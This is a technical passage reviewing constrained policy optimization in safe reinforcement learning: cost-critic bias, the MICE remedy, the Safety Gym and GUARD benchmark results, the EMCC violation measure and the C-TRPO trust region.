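The false cost reductions that CPO predicts are a related selection effect, but they distort the predicted cost of a policy update, whereas Gao and colleagues measured the critic's estimates of state values. CPO collects the next batch with the new policy, which gives the critic new training targets, so the effect need not build up in the critic as it does in Q-learning.

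CPO also does not generally minimize cost. When the limit does not bind, it takes the TRPO step and ignores cost. If minimization caused the underestimation, the bias should grow while the policy is reducing cost and shrink when the limit has no influence. Gao and colleagues expect the bias particularly during violations, but comparing the critic's errors above and below the limit would test this explanation better than their overall curves do.

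### Slow critics and rare costs

Gao and colleagues suggest a simpler cause in an appendix. A randomly initialized critic probably underestimates costs in high-cost regions at first. If each update moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to a correct target, $(1-\alpha)^m$ of the initial error remains after $m$ updates. With $\alpha=0.01$, that is 37 per cent after 100 updates.

A critic can also lag behind a changing policy. If the true cost return rises by 2 at every update and refitting closes half the gap, the critic settles at 2 below the true value. If the cost return instead falls by 2 per update, the critic settles at 2 above it. Lag alone therefore cannot explain underestimation that persists during recovery, when the cost return should be falling.

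Rare costs are even harder for the critic to estimate, and they make underestimates more common than overestimates without necessarily lowering the average estimate. Suppose one episode in 100 has a cost of 100 and the others have none. About 60 per cent of batches of 50 episodes would contain no cost, and a critic fitted to only one of those batches would predict zero. A critic fitted to one of the other batches would predict too much, and the average prediction across all batches would still be correct.

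Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, argue that this problem worsens as training succeeds, because a safer policy produces fewer violations from which to learn. They analyse a critic that predicts the average of $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of $N$ and $K$ sampled trajectories, the average relative error is at most

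$$\frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma}{\sqrt K}+\frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\sigma^2}{\gamma^{\mu}}.$$

Suppose $\gamma=0.99$, $K=100$ and the chance of a violation at each step falls from 1 in 50 to 1 in 200. The bound rises from 46 per cent to about 3,000 per cent, while the actual relative error rises only from about 3.5 to 9 per cent. The bound's second term does not shrink with more trajectories, although the sample average converges to the true value. The argument is right that the relative error grows as violations become rarer, but the bound greatly exaggerates the increase.

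Their measurements are better evidence. By the end of training, violations made up less than 1 per cent of the stored samples in nearly all of their 14 tasks. Adding a second policy that violates the constraint on purpose gave roughly ten times as many violating samples in most tasks. In the four tasks where they compared the critics on 100,000 states, the errors became much more tightly centred on zero. This remedy is suitable only for simulators, and the method, unlike CPO, reuses data from older policies.

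*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) also measured the critic's bias in a method that reuses old data. In navigation tasks with sparse costs, the critic's estimates were too low early in training, while the policy exceeded its cost limit. The bias then converged to zero. The paper attributes the bias to the sparse costs and considers underestimation a bigger obstacle in these tasks than the way the agent explores.

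| Explanation | When the critic would be too low | Relevance to CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Minimization over noisy estimates | While the policy reduces its estimated cost | Weak for the critic, since its targets contain no minimum |
| Low starting values | Early in training | Plausible |
| Lag behind the policy | While the true cost rises | Plausible, but lag reverses the error when cost falls |
| Rare costs | In most batches, though not necessarily on average | Plausible, especially for nearly safe policies |

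No single explanation accounts for a bias that persists throughout training. Gao and colleagues measure the bias more convincingly than they explain it. Their measurement also does not show how much of the bias carries over into $b$, because an error shared by all states would cancel out.

### A memory of unsafe states

Gao and colleagues' remedy, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), adds an artificial cost near states where the agent has recently incurred real costs. The memory stores states from the previous policy's data that had a positive cost. A fixed random projection first reduces each state's dimensions, which speeds up comparison and approximately preserves distances.

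For a new state $s$, MICE finds the $k=10$ nearest remembered states. With $\ell_i$ for the distance to the $i$-th of them and $\xi=0.001$, the intrinsic cost is

$$c^I(s)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2+\xi}}.$$

If all ten lie at a distance of 0.1, the intrinsic cost before normalization is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.10. The critic and the cost advantages then use $C+\beta c^I$ instead of the task's cost $C$, where $\beta$ is an adjustable factor. Gao and colleagues use this cost in both CPO and the PID Lagrangian method. In CPO, the trust region also helps by keeping the new policy close to the old one, which makes the remembered states more relevant.

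The intrinsic cost depends only on the current state, so it is the same for every action taken there. It affects $b$ through later states, when GAE or the critic passes the added cost back to the actions that led to them. For example, the estimated cost of moving a robot arm towards a remembered position over the walkway would be higher even before the arm arrived.

MICE uses a form of cost shaping. It adds a measure of resemblance to past danger to the cost, whereas Achiam and colleagues added a predicted probability of danger. A memory can affect the cost as soon as the agent stores a violation, without waiting for a network to learn, but it gives no warning of kinds of danger that the previous policy never encountered.

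### The correction factor

To avoid too much caution, MICE adjusts $\beta$ after each update of the critic. Let $\epsilon_n$ be the critic's estimate minus the true value after update $n$, and $\alpha$ the critic's step size. The new factor is

$$\beta_{n+1}=\max\Big(0,\;\gamma^n\Big(\beta_n-\frac{\alpha\,\epsilon_n}{c^I}\Big)\Big).$$

An underestimate of the cost makes $\epsilon_n$ negative and raises the factor, while an overestimate lowers it. The true value is unknown, so Gao and colleagues approximate it with the discounted cost along trajectories from the current policy. The same trajectories could provide training targets for the critic, so it is unclear why the correction should go through an artificial cost.

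The multiplier $\gamma^n$ makes the correction fade even if the bias remains. At $\gamma=0.99$, the multiplier is 0.37 after 100 updates and 0.007 after 500. Gao and colleagues need this fading to prove that the critic converges to the correct values, because a lasting intrinsic cost would keep the estimates too high. The proof also assumes a finite problem, a separate table entry for every state-action pair, and infinitely many visits to each pair, none of which holds for a neural network.

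### The altered violation bound

Gao and colleagues derive a version of CPO's Proposition 2 with an additional term:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d-I+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad I=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{k+1}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\beta\,c^I(s_t)\Big].$$

A lower upper bound does not imply that the new policy is less likely than CPO's to exceed the limit, although the MICE paper concludes that it is. CPO with a limit of $d-I$ would have the same bound, so the theorem describes the effect of subtracting a margin from the limit. The theorem also assumes exact cost advantages, so it cannot show that MICE corrects a critic's errors.

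Another error in the proof is that $I$ averages the intrinsic cost over the new policy's states, while the constraint in the update averages it over the old policy's. As a result, the printed bound becomes lower if the new policy moves closer to remembered dangers. Using the old policy's states in $I$ fixes this, but the margin is still small compared with the last term, whose coefficient is about 1,400 at MICE's settings of $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$. A margin of 10 offsets an $\epsilon_C$ of only 0.007.

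The practical update for MICE with CPO solves a linearized problem in which Gao and colleagues still define $c$ as $J_C(\pi_k)-d$, without the average intrinsic cost. The constraint therefore omits the margin $I$, and the intrinsic cost affects the update only through the gradient.

### Bias correction or safety margin

Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit. Each run lasted 10 million time steps, with six random seeds per method and a cost limit of 25. In the navigation tasks, MICE violated the cost limit much less than the competing methods, with similar or higher returns. In the running tasks, it stayed within the cost limit throughout training. MICE also did better in direct comparisons with CPO and the PID Lagrangian method, although CPO earned more reward in one navigation task while exceeding the cost limit.

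The critic's estimates were higher with MICE than with the other methods, and their bias approached zero. Gao and colleagues also tried a remedy modelled on TD3, training two cost critics and using the higher estimate. This reduced the underestimation in two navigation tasks but did not remove it, and they attribute the remainder to correlated errors in the two networks. Using the higher estimate raises the result whatever caused the original error, so the reduction does not confirm the minimization argument.

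To test whether MICE only makes the agent more conservative, Gao and colleagues replaced the intrinsic cost with constants of 3, 5 and 15. Returns fell, and the agent violated constraints more often with a constant of 5 than with 3. They conclude that MICE does more than add caution.

The ablation shows that the added cost must depend on the state, but a constant is a poor substitute for a moderate safety margin around dangerous states. A cost of 3 added to every step without scaling contributes 300 to every policy's discounted cost at $\gamma=0.99$, which makes a limit of 25 unreachable if $c$ includes the constant. If $c$ does not include it, the constant gives no reason to prefer one action to another.

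It would be more informative to compare MICE with CPO using cost shaping, or with CPO using a lower cost limit chosen to give the same average cost as MICE. If MICE still earned more reward, its advantage would have to come from better estimates or better placement of the added cost. Training a critic on many more episodes could distinguish between these two explanations.

On the present evidence, MICE partly corrects the cost estimates and partly adds a margin to them. The bias curves support the correction, while the intrinsic cost and the violation bound resemble a margin. Gao and colleagues themselves write that the method may overestimate cost near remembered dangers to discourage exploration, and Li and colleagues describe it as deliberate overestimation.

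### Other cautious cost critics

Before MICE, *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) combined a trust region with a critic trained to overestimate the probability of catastrophic failure. The training loss pushes estimates up for actions that the current policy would choose and down for the recorded actions. If all the recorded actions came from the current policy, the two effects would cancel on average, so the overestimate depends on older data. The policy update limits the average KL divergence and enforces the failure limit with a Lagrange multiplier.

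With $m$ for the average overestimate of the cost advantages and $\zeta$ for the sampling error in the measured failure rate, their bound is

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\zeta-\frac{m}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

with high probability. Here too, the overestimate acts as a margin, but Bharadhwaj and colleagues at least count the noise that CPO's bound omits. They report up to 50 per cent fewer catastrophic failures than earlier safe exploration methods. The critic is not solely responsible for that figure, because their agent also uses it to screen actions before carrying them out and draws up to 100 alternatives when an action looks too risky.

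More recent methods tie the amount of caution to uncertainty in the cost estimates. *Don't Trade Off Safety* trains several cost critics and judges safety by an upper confidence bound, which is higher where the critics disagree. This narrows the set of policies it accepts as safe. Li and colleagues also use disagreement between critics, each of which predicts a distribution of costs, and limit the KL divergence between the exploration policy and the policy being trained. They warn that their critics may agree too closely in unfamiliar states, where caution matters most, because they all learn from similar gradients.

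Pessimism can give a strict guarantee in small problems. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that guarantees no constraint violation in any episode, even when the transition probabilities are unknown at the start. The method learns a model of a problem with finitely many states and actions, so the agent can count how often it has taken each action in each state. A robot arm with continuous joint angles almost never returns to exactly the same state, so its designer has to rely on a network's estimate of its own uncertainty.

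## Cost violations measured in experiments

In the 2017 experiments that introduced it, CPO kept its cost close to the limit. Later benchmarks with harder tasks found it well over.

### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues trained a point robot that moves on a plane, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid, all in simulation. In the Circle task, a robot at position $(x,y)$ with velocity $(v_x,v_y)$ receives

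$$R=\frac{x\,v_y-y\,v_x}{1+\big|\sqrt{x^2+y^2}-\rho\big|},\qquad C=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }|x|>x_{\lim}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The reward favours running fast along a circle of radius $\rho$, while every time step outside a central strip incurs a cost. For the humanoid, the circle had a radius of 10 and the strip, which had no walls, extended 2.5 to either side, so about 84 per cent of the circle lay outside it.

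In the Gather task, a robot earns a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. The point robot faced two apples and eight bombs per episode. Its cost limit of 0.1 allowed it to hit a bomb in about one episode in ten. The ant faced eight apples and eight bombs, and falling over ended its episode with a reward of −10.

The experiments covered every pairing of robot and task except the humanoid with Gather. Each method ran with five random seeds on the point robot's tasks and ten on the others. Plain TRPO exceeded the limits, which confirmed that the limits conflicted with the reward.

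The Lagrangian baseline used the same trust region, batch sizes and advantage estimates as CPO. Achiam and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01 for its multiplier and reported results for 0.01, which worked better. The baseline usually met the cost limit by the end of training, but before then it often exceeded the limit or overcorrected. CPO approximately enforced the limit in all five tasks, generally without losing return. In the two point-robot tasks, CPO's cost followed the limit almost exactly.

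The main learning curves show the shaped cost in the four tasks that used shaping, so they do not show how much time the robots spent in unsafe states. In the point robot's Gather task, which had no shaping, CPO kept the true cost near its limit.

CPO also had unusually good cost estimates in the point robot's tasks because each batch contained many episodes. A batch of 50,000 time steps held more than 3,300 episodes of Gather and at least 770 of Circle, compared with 200 episodes per batch for the ant and 50 for the humanoid. CPO followed its limit most closely in the tasks with the most episodes, but those tasks also had the simplest robot, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of more episodes from that of a simpler robot.

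Another comparison replaced the limit with a fixed penalty on the shaped cost, using coefficients of 1, 5 and 50. On the ant's Circle task, a coefficient of 1 was too small and 5 was too large. A value in between might have worked, but finding it would have taken more training runs, some of which would probably also have been unsafe.

### Safety Gym in 2019

Two years later, Ray and colleagues tested CPO on 18 Safety Gym tasks and found that it failed to fully satisfy the constraint on nearly all of them. Achiam was an author of both studies.

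In these tasks, a simple Point robot, a wheeled Car or a four-legged Doggo moves to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. Obstacles include hazardous areas, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. Each pairing of robot and task has two constrained levels, the second with more obstacles. The layout changes every episode, so a robot cannot memorize a safe route.

Each time step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1, and Ray and colleagues limited the total cost to 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. They trained each method three times per task. Each run lasted 10 million steps for the Point and Car robots and 100 million for the Doggo robot.

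They measured results relative to PPO trained without a cost limit. Apart from a safeguard against division by zero, their normalized violation is

$$\frac{\max(0,\;J_C-25)}{J_C^{\text{PPO}}-25},$$

where both costs are averages per episode at the end of training. A value of 1 means that a method ended as far over the limit as unconstrained PPO. The table also shows returns as a fraction of PPO's.

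| Tasks | CPO: return | CPO: violation | TRPO-Lagrangian: return | TRPO-Lagrangian: violation | PPO-Lagrangian: return | PPO-Lagrangian: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six with Point | 1.005 | 0.353 | 0.565 | 0.014 | 0.348 | 0.054 |
| Six with Car | 0.794 | 0.361 | 0.374 | 0.022 | 0.373 | 0.004 |
| Six with Doggo | 0.552 | 1.065 | 0.054 | 0.019 | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| All 18 | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.240 | 0.026 |

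In a task where unconstrained PPO ended with a cost of 125, a violation of 0.593 would mean a final cost of about 84, more than three times the limit.

The Lagrangian figures are close to what a method exactly at the limit would score. Only measured costs above 25 add to the violation, so noise alone produces a small positive average. With the standard error of 7.3 from the earlier invented example, a policy with a true cost of 25 would have an average measured excess of about 2.9. That is a normalized violation of 0.029 if PPO's excess is 100.

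On the Doggo tasks, CPO's average violation was higher than unconstrained PPO's but lower than unconstrained TRPO's (1.513). The Lagrangian methods kept Doggo safe but earned almost no reward. Ray and colleagues conclude that none of the constrained methods learned to walk both safely and usefully. Their ranking rule places any policy that meets the limit above any policy that does not, so CPO ranks below the Lagrangian methods despite earning more reward.

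### Explaining the reversal

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors and infer that the Safety Gym tasks are harder than the 2017 tasks. They acknowledge that the result contradicts the earlier comparison.

Differences in the experiments may have contributed:

| | 2017 experiments | Safety Gym study |
|---|---|---|
| Cost shaping | In four of five tasks | None |
| Episodes per batch | 50 to more than 3,300 | 30 or 60 |
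| Hidden layers of the policy network | 64 and 32 units | 256 and 256 units |
| Cost under the limit | Discounted | Undiscounted |

Ray and colleagues tuned each type of algorithm by hand and warn that the results may not show any of them at its best.

These differences alone cannot easily explain the reversal. The Lagrangian methods had the same small batches and no shaping, yet they stayed near the limit. Noise in the measured cost should also leave a policy under its limit about as often as over it. A large average violation requires a consistent bias, such as the false cost savings described earlier. A Lagrangian multiplier can eventually correct such a bias.

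In his 2021 thesis, Achiam accepted that Lagrangian methods met the safety goals more reliably than CPO on this broader set of tasks. He wrote that approximation errors keep CPO from satisfying its constraints on harder tasks, but he still considered CPO's fast adaptation an advantage.

The thesis presents the PID Lagrangian method as combining that speed with the reliability of Lagrangian methods. An ordinary multiplier responds only to the accumulated sum of past violations, so the PID version can react sooner, without relying on CPO's linearized cost prediction. Achiam reports that this small change made training significantly more stable and robust. His criticism of CPO is more credible because he was its first author, although by then he was also presenting a replacement.

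He writes that Safety Gym can show whether a learning procedure is well designed, but that its hazards are too crude to show whether a system is safe to deploy.

### GUARD and a limit of zero

The 2017 and 2019 studies are now mainly of historical interest because later benchmarks cover more robots and methods. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compares unconstrained TRPO with seven safe methods built on it, including CPO. Its robots include arms, a drone and several legged machines.

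The cost limit in these experiments was zero. No method, including CPO, met this limit in any of the 18 tasks where a robot had to reach goals. Half of these tasks had fixed hazards and half had "ghosts", which move slowly towards the robot. With a limit of zero, a single unsafe step in the final measurements counts as a violation, so the size of the cost is more informative than the number of failures. The table gives final returns and costs per episode, averaged over two runs.

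| Task | TRPO: return | TRPO: cost | TRPO-Lagrangian: return | TRPO-Lagrangian: cost | CPO: return | CPO: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, hazards | 26.2 | 7.5 | 25.5 | 2.5 | 25.9 | 3.2 |
| Ant, hazards | 59.4 | 8.0 | 35.0 | 2.8 | 60.2 | 8.1 |
| Humanoid, hazards | 11.7 | 8.2 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 12.0 | 6.1 |
| Three-joint arm, hazards | 19.9 | 23.9 | 6.1 | 2.1 | 16.3 | 22.1 |
| Three-joint arm, ghosts | 94.7 | 35.7 | 15.5 | 7.5 | 114.9 | 15.2 |

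CPO ended with a lower cost than unconstrained TRPO on 15 of the 18 tasks, but the reduction was usually modest. Its final cost averaged 77 per cent of TRPO's, while TRPO-Lagrangian's averaged 42 per cent. TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower final cost than CPO on 16 tasks, but CPO had a higher return on 17.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that CPO and closely related methods keep rewards close to those of unconstrained training by sacrificing safety, particularly with complex robots. Lagrangian methods are more likely to lower the cost by reducing reward. Experiments in Safety Gym showed the same pattern.

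The test may have been unusually hard on CPO because a limit of zero suits the Lagrangian method. With that limit, the measured excess is never negative, so the multiplier can only rise and the method avoids the swings that Achiam and colleagues criticized.

A limit of zero also makes CPO more vulnerable to overestimates of the cost gradient. These make its steps less safe when the policy is over the limit, as it is at almost every update when the limit is zero. Achiam and colleagues lowered the GAE factor for cost to 0.5 on complex robots to avoid such overestimates. Zhao and colleagues list only one factor for all advantages, which is 0.95 in their text and 0.97 in their table of settings. An overestimated gradient could explain why CPO's results on the ant resemble TRPO's, but confirming this would require a rerun with a lower factor for cost.

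### What CPO's extra reward is worth

High returns are weak evidence for a method that exceeds its cost limit, because ignoring the limit makes them easier to achieve. A fairer comparison would match the methods' average costs. To do this, a designer could choose randomly between the TRPO policy and the TRPO-Lagrangian policy before each episode. Adjusting the probability of choosing each policy would give any average cost between those of the two.

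For a two-legged walker among hazards, TRPO had a return of 56.7 and a cost of 9.8, TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 33.8 and a cost of 3.4, and CPO had a return of 51.9 and a cost of 8.0. Using the TRPO policy in about 73 per cent of episodes and the TRPO-Lagrangian policy in the rest would match CPO's cost and give a return of 50.4, slightly less than CPO's.

The same calculation gives CPO a better trade-off between reward and cost than a coin toss between the other two policies on ten of the 18 tasks, and a worse one on seven. On the remaining task, the ant among hazards, CPO had both the highest return and the highest cost of the three policies. Overall, CPO did little better than the coin toss. Most of the differences are small, and two runs per task are too few to show which is better.

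CPO did best with the two robot arms facing ghosts. With the three-joint arm, it earned more reward than TRPO at less than half the cost. PCPO, a relative of CPO that takes a reward step and then projects the policy back towards the limit, did even better, with a return of 126.4 and a cost of 10.2. This makes it less likely that CPO's result was luck. With the six-joint arm, CPO's return was 10.0, while no other method exceeded about 1.0, but one lucky run out of two could explain that difference.

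### Implementation and tuning

More recent trials with a limit of 25 give a clearer idea of how far CPO exceeds a nonzero limit. In Agnihotri and colleagues' 2024 experiments with e-COP, CPO finished 33 and 40 per cent over the limit on the two tasks described earlier. But they ran CPO as a baseline for their own method, and researchers usually have less reason to tune a baseline.

Implementation errors can also affect the measured cost violations. The sign and unit errors in OmniSafe's published version, described earlier, change which step CPO takes, so results from that version reflect both the method and those errors.

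Tuning is harder to assess. In his thesis, Achiam writes that differences in reported performance in deep learning often come from subtle, undeclared differences in tuning. His main example is methods that reward agents for exploring unfamiliar states. When other researchers compared several of these methods on more equal terms, the newer ones no longer outperformed an older one. He does not apply this lesson to CPO, but CPO and the Lagrangian method it is compared with are also closely related, since their steps often differ only in the multiplier.

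Zhao and colleagues used the same network sizes, learning rates and trust-region radius for every method and tuned the settings specific to each one. TRPO-Lagrangian therefore had a tuned learning rate for its multiplier, a setting with no equivalent in CPO. The settings that matter most to CPO, such as the radius and the GAE factor for cost, were shared by all methods. The radius was 0.02, twice the value used in 2017. A smaller radius or larger batches might have reduced CPO's violations.

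Lagrangian methods had lower costs than CPO in both Safety Gym and GUARD, despite different limits, robots and network sizes. The two benchmarks are not fully independent, however, because GUARD builds partly on Safety Gym and on teaching code that Achiam wrote. The main evidence that CPO is safer is still the 2017 CPO study, which used larger batches and cost shaping, both of which help CPO. A comparison that gave both methods large batches, shaping and separately tuned cost estimates would be more informative than another test with default settings.

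### Violations during training

CPO was designed for robots that must be safe while they learn. Final costs do not measure safety during learning, but the cost rate introduced earlier covers all of training.

In GUARD, this measure narrows the gap between the methods. Averaged over the 18 goal tasks, costs relative to unconstrained TRPO were:

| Method | Final policy | Whole of training |
|---|---|---|
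| CPO | 77 per cent | 77 per cent |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 42 per cent | 57 per cent |

TRPO-Lagrangian incurs much of its cost early in training because the multiplier takes time to rise. With the walker among hazards, its final cost was 3.4 per episode, but its average over all of training was 5.3 per 1,000 time steps. CPO had a final cost of 8.0 and an average of 8.2 in the same units. Comparing only the final policies therefore exaggerates how much safer TRPO-Lagrangian was overall.

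Even so, CPO's cost rate was not lower than TRPO-Lagrangian's on any of these tasks, and the two were equal on three, to the precision reported. In Safety Gym, where the cost limit of 25 allows the Lagrange multiplier to fall as well as rise, CPO's cost rate was 65 per cent of unconstrained PPO's, compared with 27 per cent for TRPO-Lagrangian. Neither benchmark supports the 2017 finding that CPO is the safer of the two during training.

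Ray and colleagues point out that both methods must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them, because they learn only from fresh data and have no model of their environment. They suggest that algorithms with a memory or a learned model may further reduce the cost incurred during training.

### Long unsafe stretches

An average cost also does not show how violations are distributed over time. Suppose a robot arm is allowed to spend an average of 25 of the 1,000 steps in each episode over a walkway. It could cross the edge 25 times for one step each, or stay over the walkway for 25 steps in a row. It could also keep clear in 95 episodes out of 100 and spend 500 consecutive steps over the walkway in each of the other five. All three patterns have the same average cost and the same cost rate. But a person on the walkway could probably avoid a brief crossing more easily than an arm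 that blocks the way for half an episode.

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* proposes a measure that distinguishes these patterns, called the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. For an episode $\tau$ of length $\ell_\tau$, let $m_\tau$ be the longest run of consecutive steps with a cost. If $D$ is the set of episodes in one batch, then

$$\text{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{m_\tau}{\ell_\tau}\Big],$$

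where the expectation is an average over the batches collected during training. For the arm, the scattered crossings give 0.001 and the single stretch in each episode gives 0.025. The third pattern gives 0.5 for any batch that contains one of the bad episodes.

The paper calculates EMCC separately for each third of training because agents explore differently during training, probably most at the start. EMCC can also average only the worst share of batches. The paper argues that short crossings into the unsafe region are less harmful than long stretches there, and more useful for learning because they show the agent where the region's boundary lies.

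The paper tests CPO and four other methods on several tasks, including a simple one called Circle2D. The agent tries to get as close as possible to the centre of a circular unsafe region, in episodes of 50 steps with a cost limit of 5. The best safe position is in a corridor on the far side. Neither CPO nor TRPO-Lagrangian safely settled there on any of the four difficulty levels. Only two methods, both of which reuse stored data, had runs that reached it, and only on the two easiest levels.

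EMCC counts every step with a cost equally, regardless of severity, and it depends on the number of episodes in a batch because it takes the maximum over them. Suppose an agent spends half an episode in continuous violation with probability 0.1 and otherwise incurs no cost. Its EMCC would be 0.05 with one episode per batch and about 0.33 with ten, for the same behaviour. In the paper's Circle2D tests, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected ten episodes at a time, while the three methods that reuse stored data collected one. If each collection counts as a batch, EMCC is a fair comparison between CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, but it puts both at a disadvantage against the other three.

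## Trust regions shaped by the cost constraint

CPO's trust region has the same shape however close the policy is to its cost limit, so a single update can use up all the remaining slack. C-TRPO narrows the region in the direction of rising cost as the slack runs out. SB-TRPO and CSPO instead change the update once the policy is over its limit.

### A divergence that includes the cost

C-TRPO, short for Constrained TRPO, is the method that *Embedding Safety into RL* proposes. Write $m=d-J_C(\pi_k)$ for the slack, and $z$ for the rise in cost that the surrogate predicts for a new policy. C-TRPO adds a term in $z$ to the KL divergence and keeps the sum within the radius:

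$$\bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)+\beta\,\Psi(z)\le\delta,\qquad \Psi(z)=\phi(m-z)-\phi(m)+\phi'(m)\,z.$$

Here $\phi$ is a convex function that becomes infinitely steep as the slack approaches zero. $\Psi$ measures how far $\phi$ rises above its tangent line at the current slack, so it is zero when the predicted cost stays the same and positive otherwise. It is defined as infinite when $z$ exceeds $m$. The parameter $\beta$ sets the weight of the cost term, and the update approaches CPO's as $\beta$ approaches zero.

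The paper considers two choices of $\phi$:

| $\phi(u)$ | $\Psi(z)$ | Value at the predicted limit, $z=m$ |
|---|---|---|
| $-\log u$ | $\log\frac{m}{m-z}-\frac zm$ | Infinite |
| $u\log u$ | $z-(m-z)\log\frac{m}{m-z}$ | $m$ |

The experiments use $u\log u$ because it performed better. With this choice, $\Psi$ reaches only $m$ near the limit, although the paper states that it grows without bound. A policy with very little slack can therefore use all of it and stay inside the trust region. The added term grows without bound for both choices in the idealized version of the method, which measures the divergence in the opposite direction.

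### The step with little room left

Like TRPO, C-TRPO replaces the divergence with a quadratic:

$$\tfrac12\,x^T\big(H+\beta\,\phi''(m)\,bb^T\big)\,x\le\delta,$$

where $\phi''(m)$ is $1/m$ for $u\log u$ and $1/m^2$ for $-\log u$. The step is the TRPO step with this matrix in place of $H$. It needs only one run of the conjugate gradient method, compared with CPO's two.

Suppose a policy has one parameter, and raising it increases both reward and cost. Let $H=1$, $b=1$, $\delta=0.02$ and $\beta=1$. The proposed steps, before any line search, are:

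| Slack $m$ | CPO | C-TRPO with $u\log u$ | C-TRPO with $-\log u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.082 | 0.039 |
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.044 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.002 |

CPO takes the full step until the slack falls below 0.2, then moves exactly to the limit. C-TRPO starts shortening its steps earlier. In the last row, however, the $u\log u$ version proposes a step twice as long as the slack, because the quadratic doesn't account for the limit. The line search rejects this step and, with a shrinking factor of 0.8, accepts one of about 0.008, which uses most of the slack.

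This overshoot can occur only when the slack is below $2\delta/\beta$, which is 0.02 at the common settings of $\delta=0.01$ and $\beta=1$. That threshold is negligible if the program counts costs as episode totals with a limit of 25. But the paper's definitions use average costs per step, and 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 is an average of only 0.025. Unlike the logarithmic term, the $u\log u$ term depends on the units of cost.

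The quadratic also limits steps that lower the cost as much as steps that raise it. If raising reward meant lowering the parameter, away from the limit, then at a slack of 0.05 CPO would take the full step of 0.2, while the $u\log u$ version of C-TRPO would still move only 0.044.

With more parameters, C-TRPO can change the direction of its step instead of shortening it. In the earlier two-parameter example with a slack of 0.05, CPO's step was $(0.164,-0.114)$, which used all the slack. C-TRPO's step is $(0.143,-0.136)$, which raises the predicted cost by only 0.007 but has a predicted gain 13 per cent smaller than CPO's. At a slack of 0.3, the whole KL region satisfies the limit and CPO takes the TRPO step. C-TRPO still turns away from the limit, and its predicted gain is a quarter smaller.

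### What C-TRPO guarantees

If a program had the true cost return of every candidate policy, it could carry out the idealized update exactly, and every policy in the trust region would be feasible.

For the practical update, the paper proves a bound like CPO's Proposition 2, with $\delta-\beta\Psi(z)$ in place of $\delta$ in the error term. In the two-parameter example, this reduces the error allowance by about 1 per cent, so the lower surrogate cost matters more than the tighter bound.

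The paper proves its strongest results for a continuous version of the method, in which the policy follows the modified natural gradient in infinitely small steps. If the policy starts within its limits, it never leaves them, and its return converges to the best that any feasible policy can achieve. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, exact gradients, and parameters that can represent every policy and adjust it in every direction. None of these assumptions holds in practice for a neural-network controller trained from samples.

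The convergence result does show an advantage over penalties. C-TRPO's barrier changes only the path to the optimum, whereas a barrier added to the objective can shift the optimum itself away from the limit. If several feasible policies are optimal, the continuous method converges to the one closest to its starting policy under the new divergence.

When sampling or approximation errors put the policy over its cost limit, C-TRPO switches to CPO's recovery step under the ordinary KL divergence. In the experiments, recovery continues until the measured cost falls to 80 per cent of the limit.

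### C-TRPO's trials

As with e-COP, the developers of all three methods in this section ran the comparisons themselves, so the same caution about baselines applies.

*Embedding Safety into RL* tests C-TRPO on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. Four are navigation tasks, and four reward a robot for running but impose a cost for high speed. Each method trained for 10 million time steps with five seeds, under the benchmark's usual cost limit of 25. The main safety measure is cost regret, which adds up the excess over the limit across all updates. Periods below the limit do not offset this excess, as they would in the cost rate.

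| Task | CPO: return | CPO: final cost | CPO: regret | C-TRPO: return | C-TRPO: final cost | C-TRPO: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 3,107 | 25.1 | 1,324 | 3,099 | 18.8 | 244 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 2,824 | 23.1 | 1,142 | 2,834 | 20.0 | 105 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 1,696 | 25.7 | 3,568 | 1,669 | 20.4 | 1,056 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 5,570 | 16.2 | 117 | 5,513 | 12.2 | 186 |
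| Racecar Circle | 29.8 | 23.1 | 2,247 | 30.3 | 21.7 | 1,466 |
| Point Goal | 20.4 | 28.2 | 2,532 | 20.9 | 29.6 | 2,460 |
| Point Push | 0.7 | 28.9 | 2,701 | 0.9 | 27.1 | 2,626 |
| Car Button | 1.1 | 33.5 | 6,067 | 1.0 | 36.8 | 6,300 |

C-TRPO cut regret by 70 to 91 per cent on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper with almost no loss of return. On Point Goal, Point Push and Car Button it made little difference, and both methods ended over the limit.

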